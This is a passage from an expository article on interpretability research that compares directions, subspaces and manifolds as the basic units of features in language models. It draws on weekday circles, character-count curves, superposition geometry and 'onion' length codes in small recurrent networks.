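Engels and colleagues take the irreducible feature as the unit, which occupies a subspace of one or more dimensions. The best argument for this is that the choice of axes within a subspace is often arbitrary. In the weekday plane, the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are no better as features than (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a later layer can read the plane equally well with either pair. *From Directions to Regions* also uses subspaces as its basic unit, but assigns a separate subspace to each region of activation space, so a long curve would pass through several regions.

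The main argument for manifolds is that a subspace doesn't determine where the values lie within it. If Tuesday and Friday swapped places, the seven days would still span the same plane, but some neighbouring days would no longer be close together. Modell and colleagues connect distance along a curve to the distance between the values it represents, and Bhalla and colleagues want future methods to treat geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability. Wurgaft and colleagues propose a manifold's intrinsic coordinates as the units of causal analysis, so an experimenter studying a circle should change the angle.

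These positions differ less than they seem to. Bhalla and colleagues assume a sum of manifolds, which reduces to the usual sum of directions if every manifold is a ray. Their criterion for capturing a manifold concerns only its subspace, so an autoencoder could meet it without any element revealing the curve's shape. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same study, calls curved geometry essential but adds that straight lines are much easier to work with.

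*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas by treating features as tangent directions, the directions in which one can move along a manifold from a given point. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the direction for "later in the week" is (0, 1) at Monday but (−0.78, 0.62) at Tuesday. Each direction is accurate only near its own point, so we still need the curve to know how the direction changes.

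### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's character count as ten dictionary elements, as a six-dimensional subspace, as a curve, and as 150 probes, one for each count. They regard all four as views of the same object and do not choose one as the basic unit. The dictionary elements helped them get oriented, and the subspace was best for interventions. The curve showed more clearly how attention heads build and compare counts, and the probes helped them analyse the heads' weights. Some findings translate directly from one description to another. For example, ringing along the curve corresponds to interference between features in superposition.

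They argue for using the curve because a dictionary breaks the model into many small pieces and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". A geometric description can reduce this tax. To show roughly how large the reduction is, the table lists the number of values needed to write down each feature in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The calculation assumes that the weekdays form a perfect circle and that the counts lie on three circles, which turn once, twice and three times.

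| Description | Seven weekdays | 150 character counts |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for each value | 28,672 | 614,400 |
| Subspace, plus a position for each value | 8,206 | 25,476 |
| Subspace, plus a formula for the curve | 8,192 | 24,576 |

Almost all the saving comes from the subspace. The formula for the curve saves only 14 more numbers for the weekdays and 900 for the counts.

The curve is more useful for describing a calculation. The line-breaking study used 28 line widths, so there are up to 4,200 pairs of a count and a width. A boundary head gives each pair an attention score. If the head rotates one ideal curve relative to the other, four numbers, the offset and the sizes of the three circles, determine all these scores.

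Llama-3.1-8B seems to do calendar sums with ordinary addition, so seven labelled points in a plane explain its behaviour about as briefly as a weekday circle does. The circle would also shorten the explanation if models added days by rotation, because one rule would replace an addition table with 49 entries.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that finding the shorter, geometric description takes a lot of researcher time. It is straightforward for a known continuous quantity like a character count, but difficult for concepts without obvious coordinates.

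### Interventions on the weekdays

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing an activation's position in the weekday plane changes the model's answer. This is good evidence for treating the subspace as the basic unit, since the subspace identifies which part of the activation to replace. But knowing the plane isn't enough to predict how a particular point in it will affect the answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues add this information by defining a cost for moving through each part of activation space. Steering then follows the path h(t) with the smallest total cost,

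∫ √c(h) · |dh|, where c(h) = 1/(α·p(h) + β)

Here p(h) measures how common activations near h are, and α and β are positive constants. If distance is weighted equally everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line. If distance through empty regions is weighted more, the shortest path can follow the curve. On a weekday circle of radius one, the unweighted distance from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 along the circle and 1.95 in a straight line. The path along the circle therefore has the shorter weighted distance once the empty middle is weighted more than about 1.4 times as much as the circle.

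Steering along the curve worked better than steering in a straight line, but we would expect the same result from seven rays at known angles. To tell a continuous curve from seven rays, we need to test the points between the days. Olah suggested checking whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Gupta and colleagues ran such a test in Llama-3.1-8B, moving a day towards its neighbour hardly changed the predicted hour. Their data fit seven clusters and do not require a continuum.

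The arrangement of the clusters can still matter. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model's output probabilities for weekday questions also form a circle, because most of the probability goes to one day and most of the rest goes to the days next to it. Seven separate, suitably spaced points are enough to explain this circle. These points also fit Modell and colleagues' definition of a feature, which doesn't require continuous values.

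It is less clear whether seven points should be called a manifold. Mathematically, they form a manifold of dimension zero, but researchers usually mean something else by the word. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of it as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for the curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and leave open whether real activations meet the strict definition. The word fits character counts better, since 150 closely spaced values trace out a curve even though each count is a whole number.

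### Finding features and telling them apart

Directions are easier to find than planes or curves when researchers don't know what to look for, because a sparse autoencoder learns them without labels. Finding the weekday plane took clustering and inspection by eye as well as a sparse autoencoder, and methods that fit a curve directly usually need labelled values.

It is hard to decide what counts as one feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six elements, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. Both can reconstruct the activations, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction error alone. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse, because they can have separate elements for combinations that the model builds from simpler parts.

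Of the three proposals, only the irreducible subspace has an explicit test, but as the heptagon showed, the test is inconclusive for the weekdays. We could instead count two values as part of the same feature if activations run continuously between them. By that rule, the weekdays would be seven features in Llama-3.1-8B, because their activations form clusters, even though the clusters share a plane. The manifold methods of Modell and of Wurgaft and colleagues don't address what counts as one feature, because they start with a quantity that the researcher has already chosen.

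### Order outside superposition

The order of the weekdays also raises a problem for superposition, as Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). Suppose we had a perfect dictionary, with a clear verbal description of every element. To help someone else build an equivalent activation space, we could send them the descriptions and explain that each activation is a sum of a few element vectors. If superposition fully explained the space, they could choose almost any set of nearly perpendicular vectors. Their copy would have the same features active on the same inputs, but the weekdays would no longer be in order, and a model could do less with it. We could also send them the original vectors, but Mendel doesn't count a huge matrix as an explanation if nobody understands it.

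Sending the correlations between features might be enough, but one reply to *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that this would concede most of the argument, because the similarities between all pairs of vectors fix their arrangement completely, apart from a rotation of the whole space. A list of similarities also isn't much easier to understand than the vectors, since a dictionary of 100 million elements has about five quadrillion pairs. Geometry is useful when it replaces the list with a rule. If the seven weekdays form a regular heptagon, for example, the equal spacing determines all 21 similarities, which take just three values (0.62, −0.22 and −0.90).

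Mendel thought researchers might have to explain each shape separately, might find a general theory of where feature vectors lie and add it to the superposition hypothesis, or might replace that hypothesis altogether. Karkada and colleagues took a step towards such a general theory by deriving the circle of months from word statistics, though their work covers only a few kinds of concept.

Mendel illustrates the third with an imaginary space in which the distance between two sentences measures how much their meanings differ. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An autoencoder might therefore find elements for "blue" and "boat", even if the model worked with the distances and never used the clusters of blue things and boats as units.

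How much this matters depends on how common such geometry is. Mendel suspected that researchers found flat circles because they are easy to plot and already familiar from modular addition. One of the researchers behind the weekday study replied that they had looked through thousands of plots and interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous", though their methods might have missed some. Grouping elements that are active on the same tokens also produced no interesting clusters. Bhalla and colleagues, who later had more success using patterns of activity, call manifolds ubiquitous in language models, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote texts in which little else changed. The search through plots probably undercounts curved features, and the later tests cover only concepts where curves are likely, so neither gives a good estimate of how common curved features are.

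### Computation without features

Directions, subspaces and manifolds all describe quantities that a model stores, but some behaviour may not depend on a stored quantity. For example, when a chess program chooses a move after searching thousands of continuations, it has to store the choice, but no single vector has to represent the reason, which lies in the search as a whole. Similarly, a language model might act as if it had a goal without representing that goal anywhere. Some stored quantities may also be hard to interpret on their own. A counter of how often a step has been repeated, for instance, makes sense only as part of a procedure.

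The objection is to the stronger claim that a complete list of features would fully explain a model. It doesn't undermine features that researchers have already confirmed by intervention. In the line-breaking task, for example, the model does seem to store a character count, then use it to compute and store the number of characters remaining.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments change the quantity the model outputs, such as the weekday in the answer, rather than an intermediate step. For more abstract concepts, such as refusal or flattery, they suggest that researchers may need to combine several geometric structures, study movement over a manifold, or find "an altogether different object".

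### When length carries the meaning

All three units also assume that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Csordás and colleagues studied small recurrent networks that had to read up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. In these networks, a vector's length instead encodes a token's position in the sequence.

A two-dimensional example shows how such a code works. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes

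(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part points towards A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). The remainder is (0.01, 0.1), which points mainly towards B, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). This leaves only the last A. The researchers compare this process to peeling an onion.

The vectors still combine by addition, but scaling a vector can change which feature it represents, not just how strong the feature is. For example, multiplying the vector for "B in second place" by ten gives the vector for "B in first place". Both positions also use the same directions, so no subspace isolates one of them.

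Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts of how a network stores a sequence by changing tokens in the stored sequence and checking whether the network repeated the altered version. In the first account, each token position has its own subspace. In the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. The third is the onion. The table shows the percentage of successful changes by the number of hidden units.

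| Account | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the onion representation works for the smallest networks. They may be too small to hold 270 separate directions, one for each combination of 30 symbols and nine positions, whereas an onion needs only 30. The networks also receive each token they output as their next input, which lets them remove one layer at a time. Networks of the same size that didn't receive their own output learned linear codes instead.

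With 512 hidden units, the onion and the separate subspaces both predict more than 90 percent of the changes, although they are different accounts of how the network stores a sequence. Csordás and colleagues think the onion intervention can imitate the subspaces because it learns a separate scale for each hidden unit. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to identify the basic unit of a feature, even in a network this small.

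One response is to allow any reversible function of the activation to define features. The onion then has features, since a suitable non-linear function can separate the tokens and put them back together. But with no limit on the function, finding such features reveals very little about the network. The onion account is much more restricted because it uses one vector for each token and a simple formula for the scale at each position. Fixing two parameters of that formula in the 64-unit networks lowered the success rate from 87 to 21 percent.

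It is unknown whether language models use anything similar. An onion representation suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, but it doesn't give direct access to an arbitrary position. Rescaling activations in a transformer would not rule this out, because ABA at (1.01, 0.1) and AAB at (1.1, 0.01) would still point in different directions. Csordás and colleagues believe that transformers could learn such codes, but they have not tested this.
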